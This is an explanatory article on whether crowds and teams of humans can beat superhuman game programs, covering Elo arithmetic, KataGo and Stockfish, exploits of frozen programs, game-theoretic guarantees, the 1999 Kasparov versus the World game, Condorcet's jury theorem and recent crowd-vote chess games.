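# Crowds and teams of human players against superhuman game AI

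## Superhuman game programs and the ways numbers might help against them

Computer programs play chess, Go, poker and several video games at a level that few or no humans can match. People have kept playing against them, often in groups. Crowds have voted on moves over the internet, professionals have conferred at one board, and thousands of strangers have taken turns against the same program. These contests bear on whether many humans together can beat a program that no single human can beat.

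A crowd facing a superhuman program can vote on every move, in the hope of playing better than its members do individually. Its members can instead play separate games and compare notes afterwards, which may help them find a way to win even if they never play better. In some games, though, theory puts a firm limit on what any group can achieve.

### Superhuman play and the Elo scale

A program is superhuman at a game when it is reliably better than the best individual human under stated conditions, including thinking time, hardware and any handicap (a head start for the weaker side). A program that is superhuman in an even game can still lose if it gives a large enough handicap.

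The usual measure of "better" is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for American chess and which the international chess federation, FIDE, adopted in 1970. Players gain points when they score more than their rating predicts and lose points when they score less. The prediction depends only on the difference between two ratings, the Elo gap. If one side trails by D points, its expected score per game is

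E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half, so the expected score E is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing. Each further 400 points of deficit divides the ratio of the weaker side's expected score to the stronger side's by ten.

| Rating deficit | Expected score of the weaker side |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9.1% |
| 800 | 1.0% |

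The formula can also be rearranged to give the gap D from a score E: D = 400 × log₁₀(1/E − 1). In 2019, public teams scored about 0.58% against OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2. One divided by 0.0058 is about 172.4. Subtracting one leaves 171.4, whose logarithm is 2.234, and multiplying by 400 gives a deficit of about 890 points.

A gap of that size can hide a real improvement. Suppose cooperation makes the same side 200 points stronger, which is a large gain in chess. Its expected score rises from 0.58% to 1.8%, but it still loses about 98 games in 100. Someone who watched only a few games would see no difference.

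The rating scale cannot measure the gap between two sides when one wins every game. In its rating regulations, FIDE (2023) treats the gap implied by a score of zero as "necessarily indeterminate" and assigns it a notional 800 points. In the winter of 2016–17, a version of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, playing online as Master, won 60 games in a row against professionals. With an advantage of about 500 points, a player would have a one-in-twenty chance of such a run, and a larger advantage would make it more likely. The run therefore gives a rough lower bound on Master's advantage but no upper bound.

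### How far ahead the programs are

Magnus Carlsen led the human chess list in December 2026 with 2804 points, 12 ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). The nearest equivalent for chess programs, or engines, comes from CCRL (2026), a group of volunteers who play engines against one another. In May 2026 the free engine Stockfish 17.1 headed its list for fast games with 3792. Stockfish's developers measured a gain of up to 46 points for version 18 over version 17, and version 19, released in September 2026, added up to 44 more.

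Carlsen's rating of 2804 and Stockfish's rating of 3792 are on different scales, so the 988-point gap doesn't imply that Carlsen would score one point in about 300 games. Elo ratings describe results inside one pool of players, and adding a thousand points to everyone in a pool would leave every prediction the same. Carlsen's rating comes from slow games against humans, while Stockfish's comes from games against other programs, with two minutes per side and one extra second a move. Only a good number of games between the two pools could link the scales, and top players and top engines hardly ever play each other on even terms.

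Even lists from the same group can rate a program differently. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 in Fischer Random chess, where the pieces behind the pawns start in shuffled order, and 3829 in Chess324, a variant with a more limited shuffle. Within a single list, a gap that large would predict an 82% score for the higher-rated player, but here both ratings belong to the same program, so ratings from the two lists can't be compared. Ratings for chess and Go can't be compared either, even though the leading Go professional, Shin Jinseo of South Korea, had 3856 points on Go Ratings in May 2024, more than the best chess engine on the CCRL list for fast games.

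Time odds show more directly how far chess engines are ahead of humans. In 2020 the developers of Stockfish estimated that version 11, on an ordinary four-core processor, would match the human champion with a thousandth of his thinking time. If the champion had two hours, the engine would need about seven seconds. The estimate did not come from a match, but Stockfish has improved a good deal since.

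In Go, the evidence comes mostly from matches. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie of China 3–0 in 2017, both without a handicap. In July 2026 Shin played three games against KataGo, a free program that David Wu began and volunteers now help to train. Shin received two extra stones at the start of each game, which a report in the Guangzhou evening paper 羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), valued at about 17 points of territory. He had five hours per game, plus 30 seconds a move after that. KataGo had 20 seconds a move, and the organisers stopped it from calculating while Shin was thinking.

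Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by four and a half points, after 299 moves. He then won the third by eleven and a half, as the news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). If the stones were worth 17 points, KataGo won back about twelve of them in the second game and five or six in the third. Shin avoided fights and guarded his lead, because a program that starts a fight has usually calculated further than its opponent. Before the match, many Go professionals and commentators thought even one win would be a success for him. 观察者网 relayed a Korean view that the result proved humans can still contend with the best AI. Shin did so with two stones and far more time, so the match is not evidence that humans can contend with it in an even game. Three games are also too few to establish the size of the gap.

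### Self-play, frozen programs and exploits

KataGo and the later versions of AlphaGo owe their strength to self-play, training in which a program improves by playing against versions of itself. Volunteers lend their computers to generate KataGo's games and send them to a central server, where they are used to train the next, stronger network. Stockfish benefits from self-play indirectly, because its developers train it on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela, a chess program that learned by self-play. Self-play games contain the positions that copies of the program tend to reach, so a kind of position that almost never arises in them contributes almost nothing to training. The program may handle such positions poorly, and its results against itself will give little sign of the weakness.

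Most of the programs in these contests are also frozen, meaning they do not learn or change during the contest. Everyone who downloads Stockfish 18 gets the same engine, and this will still be true in ten years. A human champion who loses to a new idea can prepare an answer, but a frozen program will not have one until its developers update it. Its opponents can therefore take their time studying it and learn from one another's games, since they all face the same program. Its moves may still vary from game to game without any learning, because many programs choose at random among moves of nearly equal value.

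An exploit is a repeatable way of playing that beats a program because of a flaw particular to it. Because it depends on that flaw, the same method may be useless, or plainly bad, against a competent human. Amateurs have beaten KataGo this way without any handicap, using a weakness in its handling of certain encircled groups of stones. KataGo is still superhuman against ordinary strong play, but its average strength does not carry over to the worst case.

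### What theory guarantees, and what it leaves open

In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Equilibrium strategies give the strongest guarantee in two-player zero-sum games, where whatever one side wins the other loses. Every finite game of this kind has a value, which is the average result when both sides play as well as possible. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy gets at least that value on average against any opponent.

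In rock-paper-scissors, the standard small example, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option at random with probability one third. The value of the game is zero, so no opponent, however skilled, can do better than break even on average against this strategy.

The equilibrium strategy's guarantee also holds against any number of opponents working together. If a thousand grandmasters confer before every move, they must still settle on one move, whether by vote, committee, long discussion or any other procedure. They therefore amount to a single player with a single strategy, and the guarantee covers every possible strategy. Playing more games does not help them, because the guarantee applies to each game separately. Knowing the equilibrium strategy in full does not help them either.

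The guarantee holds only on average, so a group can still win a given hand of poker or round of rock-paper-scissors by luck. It also assumes that the group sees only what a single player in its seat would see. Finally, it secures no more than the value of the game, which a handicap changes. If two stones in Go are worth 17 points, even a perfect program would lose to a perfect opponent who received them.

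Exploitability measures how far a fixed strategy falls short of this ideal, as the amount the best possible opponent could win against it beyond the value of the game. An exact equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. Suppose a program plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the rounds and loses 30%, a net gain of 0.1 per round. No other reply does better, so the program's exploitability is 0.1. Yet the same program would come out ahead against a population of players who favour scissors, and would earn a good Elo rating there, because Elo averages over the opponents a program has actually met, and these may not include the one best able to exploit it.

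Chess and Go have far too many positions for anyone to have computed exact equilibrium play for the full games, so programs approximate it. Measuring how exploitable a program is would require finding the best possible opponent, which is also infeasible in practice. But people can find an opponent or method that wins more than equilibrium play would allow. Each such discovery proves that the program is exploitable by at least that much, though years without one prove little. The theoretical limit on groups therefore leaves them plenty of room against real programs, provided that somebody can find the flaw.

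### Four ways numbers could help

The most obvious way a group might help is by choosing better moves within one game. Its members may notice different things, and discussion or voting may filter out blunders. Testing this requires comparing the group with its individual members, especially the best one, against the same opponent and with the same time and tools. A close game is not enough evidence, because in games such as the one world chess champion Garry Kasparov played against an internet crowd in 1999, a good result for the crowd can come from slow play, chess engines or one gifted participant whom the others follow. A game against a human can also show only what pooling does for a crowd, not whether the gain is large enough to matter against a superhuman program.

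People can also make more attempts. If each game carries a chance p of a win, the chance of at least one win in n independent games is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.58%, about 120 games give an even chance that somebody wins, even though no player has improved. A single win therefore means little unless we also know how many games were played and lost. It also matters who won, because wins scattered over thousands of players look like chance, while repeated wins by the same few suggest that they have found a method that works.

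If one player in ten thousand discovers an exploit and describes it, the other 9,999 may be able to use it without the talent or luck that the discovery took. A frozen program is most vulnerable to this kind of sharing, because the method keeps working as long as the program stays the same. To show that an exploit can be passed on, researchers need other people, preferably weaker players, to learn it and win far more often with it than they did before. If the developers repair the program, the exploit has to be tested again on the new version.

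Alliances are possible only in games with more than two players, and there the guarantee for equilibrium strategies fails. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating alone, but two may gain by deviating together. In one simple game, three people each show heads or tails at the same moment, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them a coin. When all three choose at random, everyone breaks even on average, and no one can improve on that alone. But if two of them secretly agree on the same face before every round, the third differs from them half the time and loses an average of one coin per round, even while still choosing at random. Real games are more complicated, and allies may have reasons to betray each other. A fair comparison would test the same humans at the same table with and without coordination. It must also record what the rules allow, since poker, for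 example, treats secret partnerships as cheating.

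## Kasparov against the World, 1999

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played one game over the internet against "the World", a team whose moves were chosen by a vote open to anyone. Microsoft hosted the game on its gaming site, and the bank First USA sponsored it. Kasparov played White and won, but he needed 62 moves and four months, from 21 June to 22 October. After 53 moves the position was still a draw with correct play. Nobody on the World team was as strong as Kasparov, so people often cite the game as an example of a crowd playing better than its individual members. How far that is true, and which members deserve the credit, depends on how the World chose its moves.

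### How the World chose its moves

Each side had about a day per move. According to *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999), the site showed Kasparov's latest move every other day at 3 p.m. Eastern time. Anybody could vote for a reply until 9 a.m. the next day, and at 3 p.m. that day the site announced the winning move and four runners-up. This was a plurality vote, so a move could win even if most voters had wanted something else.

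Microsoft had appointed four young players as coaches to advise the voters: Etienne Bacrot of France, a 16-year-old grandmaster; Florin Felecan (19) and Irina Krush (15) of the United States; and Elisabeth Pähtz (14) of Germany. Each recommended a move independently, and the site showed their recommendations with Kasparov's move. The English grandmaster Danny King moderated and added commentary, usually staying neutral.

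The coaches received Kasparov's move by email the evening before it was posted, so that they could prepare their advice in time, and the rules forbade them to reveal it. So contributors to Microsoft's public bulletin board who wanted to influence a recommendation had to guess the move and work out a reply in advance. Once the move appeared, they had 18 hours to persuade other voters directly.

About 50,000 people from more than 75 countries voted at some point in the game, but a typical move drew only about 5,000 votes. Marko and Haworth's *The Kasparov-World Match* (1999) reports that 90 to 95% of these voters saw only the coaches' moves. That leaves perhaps 250 to 500 who also followed the bulletin board. Among them, 10 to 20 regular analysts won the respect of the rest and did most of the analysis. The wider team included several grandmasters, so its strongest members were far better than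 its average voter.

The average voter could be very weak. On one move, 2.4% of the votes went to illegal moves, and moves that experts considered obviously bad sometimes received up to 10%. These votes rarely mattered, because they were spread over many moves while the coaches' suggestions concentrated most of the other votes.

### Krush between the board and the voters

Marko and Haworth count the lack of an official link between the bulletin board and the coaches or voters among the event's main faults. Krush provided the link herself, which went well beyond her contract. She was the United States women's champion, but two of the other coaches had higher ratings. In the second part of her account, *Kasparov Versus the World*, she writes that as far as she could tell, she was the only coach who regularly read the board and dealt with its members.

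Her influence grew after the World adopted a new opening move that she had found, 10...Qe6. This notation means that on move 10 the World, playing Black, moved its queen (Q) to the square e6. The three dots mark a move by Black. K stands for the king, R for a rook and N for a knight, and a square with no letter before it means a pawn move.

The standard move in that position was to castle, after which White had done slightly better in many recent grandmaster games. Krush had found the queen move while looking at positions on an old pocket chess set. She showed it to two grandmasters who trained her, introduced it on the bulletin board and told Pähtz by email that she meant to propose it. At the Grandmaster Chess School in St Petersburg, Alexander Khalifman and Konstantin Sakaev independently endorsed it. The queen attacks two white pawns, but a white knight can then attack Black's king and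 rook at the same time. Black loses the rook but wins a knight and White's two central pawns. The move narrowly won the vote, and Kasparov called it "a great move, an important contribution to chess".

Krush took many later ideas from other people. Jonathan Speelman, an English grandmaster, proposed 15...Ra8. She was studying two other replies on the next move when Khalifman emailed to correct one of her assessments, which led her to 16...Ne4. Khalifman also supplied 18...f5, and analysts at SmartChess, the company that managed Krush, checked it for days before the World played it. Yaaqov Vaingorten, who used the alias "Yasha", was the first to suggest 26...f4, one of Krush's favourite moves of the game.

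With SmartChess she kept these ideas in a public analysis tree. Each branch began with a possible move, followed by the likely answers and the best replies, until the analysts could judge who stood better. Contributors could see which lines had already been refuted and work on the open ones. Other volunteers helped organise the work, including Peter Marko, who picked out the most valuable posts, and Mark Stowe, who ran a site for trial votes. Kenneth Regan, an international master and computer scientist, wrote a 30-step guide to the coming endgame, *World Team Game Strategy From Move 51 On*, and promised that any player who followed it could make a real contribution.

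To win the vote, Krush published each recommendation with detailed variations and reasons, and credited the people who had helped. From move 10 to move 50, the World played every move she recommended, including some that the other three coaches opposed.

Several of these votes were close. Kasparov's 35.Kh1 made all but one paragraph of the team's preparation useless. That paragraph, from an email Regan had sent the day before, showed that the natural continuation, with 36...b2, would lose by force. The World chose the essential 36...Kd5 by a very narrow margin. On the next move, 37...e6 won despite strong support for 37...e5, which Krush considered very weak.

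The arrangement also depended heavily on her willingness to continue. From about move 10, some people on the board insulted her and accused her of stealing ideas. Around move 35 she stopped reading it, and the volunteers who maintained the analysis files also stopped work. John O'Connell, a member of the team, organised an appeal that brought her back after a couple of days, but afterwards she ignored certain posters and everyone who wrote anonymously. By move 40 she was reading about 20 people, and by move 50 fewer than a dozen, though she also corresponded privately with Regan, Khalifman and others.

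### The queen ending

By move 50 both sides had promoted a pawn to a queen. White had one other pawn, three steps from promotion, and Black had two pawns that were further from promotion. White was trying to advance his pawn while hiding his king from the black queen's checks. Black could draw by perpetual check, by advancing a pawn fast enough to create threats, or sometimes by giving up both pawns, since a queen can often draw against a queen and one pawn.

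Endgame tables now give the correct result of each position. A computer builds such a table by working backwards from checkmate to find the outcome of every arrangement of a few pieces under perfect play. No table in 1999 covered all seven pieces on the board. Haworth (2013), in *Chess Endgame News*, checked the game against complete seven-piece tables and found that the World's first losing move was 54...b4.

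| Move the World played | Choice of the leading analysts | Vote | Position after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51...b5 | 51...Ka1 | Won by a very narrow margin, amid claims of ballot-stuffing | Draw |
| 52...Kb2 | 52...Kc1 | Won by a small margin | Draw |
| 54...b4 | 54...b4 | Won on Krush's recommendation | Lost |
| 58...Qe4 | 58...Qf5 | Won a close vote while Krush's advice was missing | Lost, as after 58...Qf5 |

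At move 51, Krush and most serious analysts wanted to move the king into the corner with 51...Ka1. She was so sure of the draw that she considered attaching a draw offer to her recommendation, but opinion on the board was against it. Instead, 51...b5 won the vote with almost no published analysis behind it. The move took a pawn out of the white queen's reach, and Krush and Regan suggest in *Black's Draw With 51...Ka1* that voters may have feared losing that pawn, though Black had at least five drawing replies to the capture. It was the first time in three months that voters had rejected Krush's recommendation.

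A contributor calling himself Jose Unodos then claimed to have stuffed the ballot for 51...b5, and described how. Microsoft replied that this was impossible. Two moves later Martin Sims, a New Zealander on the team, tried the method on 53...Qe2, which gives the queen away, and produced about 5% of the vote by himself. If 5,000 people voted, that was about 250 ballots. Krush, Regan and Hodges point out in *The Kasparov-World Queen Endgame* that this share was larger than the winning margin at move 51. Cheating could therefore have decided that vote, but the only evidence that it did is Unodos's own claim.

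At move 52 the analysts had a good move but could not get it to the voters. Carter Mobley, Ross Amann and others worked out in about 36 hours that 52...Kc1 should draw, because the king did not block its own pawn. Krush was the only coach to recommend it. Two others chose 52...Kb2, and the fourth was unavailable. King dropped his usual neutrality and argued against 52...Kc1, partly on what he called a gut feeling. The Grandmaster Chess School's website still recommended 52...Kb2, although analysts had by then answered its one remaining objection to 52...Kc1. Krush and colleagues write that every two days the team had to find the best move and gather enough votes for it.

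The losing move, 54...b4, came from the World team's own analysts. Before move 54 they had worried most about Kasparov putting his queen on f2, and had found that 54...Qd5 would then lose quickly. He put it on f4 instead, where 54...Qd5 draws. Krush, Regan and Hodges explain in *Move 54* that they applied the same verdict to this position. They took the pawn sacrifice 54...b4 from their analysis of 52...Kc1, but it did not work with the king in the corner. Regan has since said that the suggestion was originally his. Bacrot had recommended 54...Qd5, but gave no analysis to support it. Krush usually won votes because she gave reasons, and this time that favoured the losing move.

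The best-known failure came four moves later. Krush did not receive Kasparov's 58th move by email on the evening she expected it, and she went to bed because she had school tests in the morning. Paul Hodges of SmartChess warned the organisers that her advice would be late. She sent it after school, past the deadline, when no Microsoft staff were available to post it. She and Felecan recommended 58...Qf5. The other two coaches supported 58...Qe4, which won the vote, although the board's analysts already knew that it lost the game. Microsoft did not repeat the vote. Krush believes that 58...Qf5 would have won the vote if voters had seen her reasons.

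The move 58...Qf5 would still have lost against perfect play, since a table result posted in St-Jean's forum thread *Kasparov vs The World* gives White a forced mate in 79 moves after it. But it might have helped Black against a human opponent. Soon after the game, Kasparov and the grandmaster Boris Alterman published what they thought was a proof that White wins after 58...Qf5, and Regan found a mistake in their main line that would have let Black draw. Peter Karrer, another member of the team, later computed tables that confirmed the mistake and also confirmed that White had a different way to win.

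At move 59, the voters were angry and the site offered no way to resign, so they chose a move that gave away the queen. Microsoft threw out the vote and blamed ballot-stuffing, which it had earlier called impossible.

For a while the World's analysts also thought Kasparov had missed wins at moves 53 and 54. Regan withdrew the claim about move 54 on the index page for *Kasparov Versus the World*, after Helio Cardoso found a check that everyone else had overlooked, but he still believed in the win at move 53. Haworth's result rules out both wins, because the position was still a draw after 52...Kb2 and after 53...Ka1. Skilled people had studied these positions for months, without a deadline, and still got them wrong. The voters made the defence harder at moves 51 and 52, but they lost the draw later, when they followed expert advice. The tables therefore don't support the common view that the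 World lost because ordinary voters ignored their experts.

### Who was playing?

Writers on collective intelligence have treated the game as mass collaboration, in which a large group solved problems that no member could have solved alone. They stress how the World organised itself, through the discussion board, the public tree, and a coordinator who did not need to be the best player. Marko and Haworth, who admired the event, wrote that Kasparov faced an "unprecedented carbon and silicon intelligence". The emphasis on organisation has some support from an earlier game, in which the former world champion Anatoly Karpov easily beat an internet crowd that coordinated its play quite differently. However, the two games differed in too many ways to isolate the cause.

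Kasparov disagreed, saying he had really been playing SmartChess. Others have credited Krush and a few grandmasters, especially Khalifman, who won the international federation's own world championship in Las Vegas while the game was going on. On this view, the thousands of voters simply followed good advice. One club player who took part recalled that by move 18 he hardly looked at the other coaches' suggestions, because he knew whose move would win the vote.

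The voting record supports the sceptics. Krush's recommendation won every vote from move 10 to move 50, so the World would have played the same 41 moves if only she had voted. When the vote differed from her advice, at moves 51, 52 and 58, the voters chose a move that was harder to defend or that the analysts already knew to be losing. The voting itself therefore added little to the World's strength, although the need to persuade thousands of strangers may have led the analysts to write out their reasoning more fully, where others could check it.

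But the bulletin board influenced the game through more than its members' votes. Krush rejected the idea that she and her immediate circle had played alone, and in her notes she named the people who supplied particular ideas. Besides Vaingorten's pawn move and the work of Mobley and Amann, these ideas included the key points Karrer found to refute 47...Nh8, a tempting move that would have led to a lost ending. Because the event was open to everyone, it could attract such people, whom neither Microsoft nor Krush could have known in advance to invite. Most likely, a few dozen people, including a handful of strong players, found and tested ideas, and Krush decided which to put forward. No one can say how much weaker she and Khalifman would have been without the others, because they never played Kasparov by themselves under the same conditions.

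Kasparov could read most of the World's deliberations and made extensive use of them, which makes the result harder to interpret. He could see which replies the team expected and where its analysis was thin, while his own preparation stayed private. This handicapped the World and makes its resistance more impressive. He could still be surprised, and he later said that he had overlooked the defence that began with 37...e6.

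The game was between two partnerships of humans and machines, one much larger and more public than the other. Kasparov worked with strong players and the chess program Deep Junior. The World had a computer team, ran the free program Crafty, and asked for tables of endings with two queens on each side. *KQQKQQ and the Kasparov-World Game* describes how Nalimov, Wirth and Haworth supplied two of these tables. Programs of that time were poor guides to the queen ending. After the game, Karrer gave Crafty a position with only one drawing move, and Crafty had not found it after more than an hour. Krush thought that reliance on such programs had contributed to 52...Kb2, which several of them rated slightly above the alternatives.

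The slow pace also favoured the World. In an ordinary tournament game, a champion gains from remembering openings, calculating without touching the pieces and making fewer mistakes as time runs short. With a day for each move, everyone can look up openings, try variations on a board and sleep before deciding, so the weaker side makes fewer of the blunders that usually lose it games. The World also needed the time to coordinate. When the organisers considered speeding up the game by having the sides agree on several moves at once, Krush decided she would withdraw if they did.

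Ratings from ordinary tournaments therefore overstate Kasparov's advantage in this game, and even by those ratings it was not enormous. The best grandmasters helping the World were rated about 200 points below him. By the Elo formula, a player with that deficit should score 24% even alone and at normal speed, much of it through draws. With a day per move, such a player would be expected to do about as well as the World did, losing after a long game. The result is therefore weak evidence that pooling made the World stronger than its best member. The gap was also far smaller than the one between public teams and OpenAI Five, which was about 890 points.

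## When voting on moves makes a group stronger

We can learn little about voting from the 1999 game, because Krush's recommendation won every vote for 41 moves. The mathematics of voting is clearer. In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet argued that a majority can be right far more often than any one of its members. The same reasoning shows when a majority will do worse than its members, and both have happened to crowds playing chess.

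### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet considered a group that chooses between two options, one right and one wrong, by majority vote. He assumed that all voters have the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that each voter is right or wrong independently of the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that, under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows.

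A slight edge per voter is enough for voting to make a group stronger. If 101 voters are each right 55% of the time, an average of 55.6 vote correctly, with a standard deviation of 5.0. The majority is wrong only when 50 or fewer vote correctly, which is about one standard deviation below the average. This happens about 16% of the time, so the group is right about 84% of the time.

| Each voter's chance of being right | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 |
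|---|---|---|
| 55% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 16% | Under 0.1% |

In the bottom row, most voters find the same mistake attractive. Each voter has a 45% chance of avoiding it, but a group of 101 voting together has only a 16% chance, and a group of a thousand has almost none.

Voters can make the same mistake even if they vote in secret and never speak to each other, because they share evidence and ways of thinking. Chess players learn similar rules of thumb, so they tend to go wrong together in positions where a rule fails. A later version of the theorem, by the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, allows for this by letting the voters' chance of being right vary from case to case. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of cases in which its members are more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share in which they are equally likely to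 be either. Suppose chess voters are right 55% of the time in four positions out of five, and 45% of the time in the fifth. A single voter is right 53% of the time overall, while a huge crowd is right about 80% of the time. The crowd is much better on average, but it is almost certain to get the fifth position wrong.

Chess players usually have about 30 legal moves, and vote chess plays the move with the most votes, so the best move can win without a majority. In a large independent vote, the winner is the move that a typical voter is most likely to choose, and a few hundred votes are usually enough to identify it. With 250 voters, a move's share of the vote typically falls within about three percentage points of its underlying popularity, and with 16,000 voters within half a point. The extra votes can settle a close contest, but they don't change which move voters are most likely to choose.

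Condorcet's assumption of equal skill fails in any open vote, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats unequal skill as the main threat to the idea that larger groups do better. Suppose 100 voters who are right 55% of the time join one expert who is right 90% of the time. With equal votes, the majority is right about 86% of the time, so the expert would do better alone. If the organisers knew everyone's skill, they could weight each vote by the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right, which is the best rule for independent voters. The expert's vote would then count about eleven times as much as each of the others, and the group would be right about 93% of the time.

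Voters who copy an adviser informally give that person extra weight. In a 1989 model of such copying, each voter follows an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise decides alone. If the independent voters are right 55% of the time and the group is very large, the leader's choice wins every vote once more than one voter in eleven copies. The group is then exactly as accurate as the leader. This helps if the leader is much stronger than the voters, but adding more voters no longer improves the group's accuracy.

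### From one decision to a whole game

A chess game requires dozens of decisions in a row, unlike a jury's single verdict, and one bad move can lose it. A losing error is a move that turns a drawn position into a lost one. A group that avoids such errors on 98% of its moves gets through 40 moves without one in 0.98⁴⁰ of its games, or about 45%. If its members would avoid them on only 95% of moves when playing alone, they would get through 40 moves in about 13% of games. Voting would then have more than tripled the share of games without a losing error, but the group would still make one in most games. To avoid losing errors in 90% of games, it would need to avoid them on 99.7% of its moves.

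The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the opponent punishes every one. Human opponents, even champions, fail to punish some mistakes. A superhuman program punishes more of them, so the same group would lose more games against it. Errors are also not independent, because a tempting bad move often stays available for several turns. If the voters have an 80% chance of resisting it each turn, they have only about a one-in-three chance of resisting it for five turns.

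Voting also cannot produce a move that nobody has thought of. If only one participant in a thousand finds the best move, that person's vote makes no difference, but a convincing explanation might, as with Krush's new opening move in 1999. The crowd can therefore play only as well as its analysis and expert advice allow, and the vote determines how close it comes to that limit.

An exhibition game in Lisbon in November 2024 came close to testing voting separately from the search for moves. The American grandmaster Hans Niemann played 106,638 people, who voted among three moves from an adviser built on Stockfish. According to World Chess' *Hans Niemann vs You*, the adviser offered moves at grandmaster, advanced and amateur level, so the voters never had to find a strong move. They had 30 seconds for each vote, and Niemann won in 71 moves. According to the organisers' publicity in World Chess'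 *Historic Chess Record at Web Summit 2024*, almost half of the choices were grandmaster-level. If this figure counts moves played, the crowd chose a weaker move about half the time. If it counts individual votes, the voters did somewhat better than picking at random, which would give one third.

### The votes against Karpov, Anand and Carlsen

Since 1996 several champions, and one popular chess teacher, have played against open votes of this kind.

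| Opponent | Voters | Time per vote | Advisers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatoly Karpov, 1996 | About 250 per move | 10 minutes | None mentioned | Karpov won in 32 moves |
| Viswanathan Anand, 2024 | 68,969 in total | About a day | Four coaches | Anand won in 24 moves |
| Magnus Carlsen, 2025 | About 143,000 in total | 24 hours | Five coaches | Draw in 32 moves |
| Levy Rozman, 2025 | 225,054 in total | 24 hours | Two coaches | Rozman won in 41 moves |

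Karpov, then FIDE's world champion, played his game on 26 August 1996 through a website run by the Finnish telephone company. Visitors had ten minutes to propose a reply to each of his moves, and a computer played the most popular proposal. The World resigned after four and a half hours, according to RFE/RL's *Russia* (1996), which mentions neither coaches nor a rule about chess engines. Ten minutes is little time to analyse a position and persuade strangers, so the votes were probably close to the participants' first impressions.

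Anand, a former world champion from India, faced a crowd with much more time. His game on Chess.com began on 30 September 2024 and lasted 29 days, according to Popular Science's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player*, or slightly more than a day per pair of moves. Three international masters (the title below grandmaster) and one FIDE master (the title below that) gave the voters analysis and commentary. Chess.com's general rules, in *How do I play Vote Chess?*, allow players to discuss openings from game databases but forbid engines and outside help.

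The World still lost in 24 moves. Green notes in *Anand Dominates World In Historic Game* that it was the first side to leave known opening theory, as in 1999, and that its new move was good. The voters went wrong at move 14, when they captured a pawn with their queen. The English grandmaster Luke McShane (2024) explains in *End of The World*, written for the *Spectator*, that the capture was appealing because it gained material, defended another pawn and attacked a third. But it allowed Anand to bring his own queen next to the black king and start a decisive attack. Two less obvious moves, 14...Qg5 and 14...f5, were stronger. McShane also credits Anand with choosing a murky opening that gave the crowd plenty of chances to make mistakes.

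Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, began his game on 4 April 2025. He had White, and each side had 24 hours per move. The five coaches included one grandmaster, Benjamin Bok, and *Announcing Your Coaches For Magnus Carlsen Vs. The World* promised more regular guidance than in Anand's game, closer to the 1999 model. TarjeiJS counts 508,000 votes in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, or about 16,000 per move, so the average participant voted on only three or four of the 32 moves.

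The crowd nearly lost the game at move 5. Carlsen's knight stood in front of his queen, and 35% of the voters wanted to pin it with the bishop move 5...Bc5. This would have lost a piece, because the knight could capture on c6. The bishop move led the early voting, and a knight exchange beat it by about 700 votes only after a large effort in the team's discussion.

Many voters also wanted to push a pawn to c5, where it would attack Carlsen's queen for one move. The coaches objected that a pawn can never move back and that the push would leave lasting weaknesses. One coach, the American national master Dane Mattson, described the campaign against it in *Magnus Vs. The World Update*, written during the game under his username, Fischwitsch. He wrote that he urged the team to agree first on which moves to avoid, and that others posted analysis and jokes against the push. The push lost by just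 over 600 votes at move 8 but won at move 12, with more votes than the next two moves combined.

Mattson thought the pawn push was a serious mistake, and Carlsen was pleased to see it. But Carlsen had overlooked a defensive idea that equalised the game three moves later, and he came to think the push had been good. Overruling its advisers had not hurt the crowd. After the vote, the coaches tried to predict Carlsen's next moves and agree on replies in advance, so that a sound move would lead from the start and attract later voters. This makes the votes less independent, but it helps when early voters would otherwise rally behind a blunder. Voters on Chess.com can't change their votes, so supporters of a better move have to outnumber those who voted on impulse.

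The game used Fischer Random chess, also called Chess960 after its 960 possible starting positions. Random positions make memorised openings useless, so Carlsen could not draw on two decades of opening knowledge or steer the game into a line he had prepared. The crowd could not use opening databases, which Chess.com allows in ordinary vote chess and which let amateurs play the first ten or fifteen moves like grandmasters. The crowd may have lost more than Carlsen did, since everyone has time to look up openings when a move takes a day. It also had to make its own decisions from the first move, so the game is better evidence of how well it chose moves than one that began with twelve moves from a database.

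### How much one draw proves

Carlsen said that after the opening his opponents "didn't give me a single chance". Craig Clawitter, an American national master who voted in the game, told NPR he was not surprised. He predicted in Michigan Public's *Team World manages a draw in marathon chess showdown* (2025) that such games would probably end in draws from now on, and that the World might soon start winning.

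A single draw is weak evidence for that. Carlsen was rated 2837 at the time, according to *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (Crowther, 2025). The Elo formula implies that a player rated 200 points lower, the level of a strong grandmaster, would draw about 48 games in 100 against him if they never won. A player rated 400 points lower, the level of an international master, would draw about 18 on the same assumption. The draw is therefore less than three times as likely if the crowd played like the grandmaster than if it played like the international master. Tournament ratings are also only a rough guide because the game was played slowly, as in 1999. It is also unclear how much effort Carlsen put in, since he was winning two other tournaments during the opening moves.

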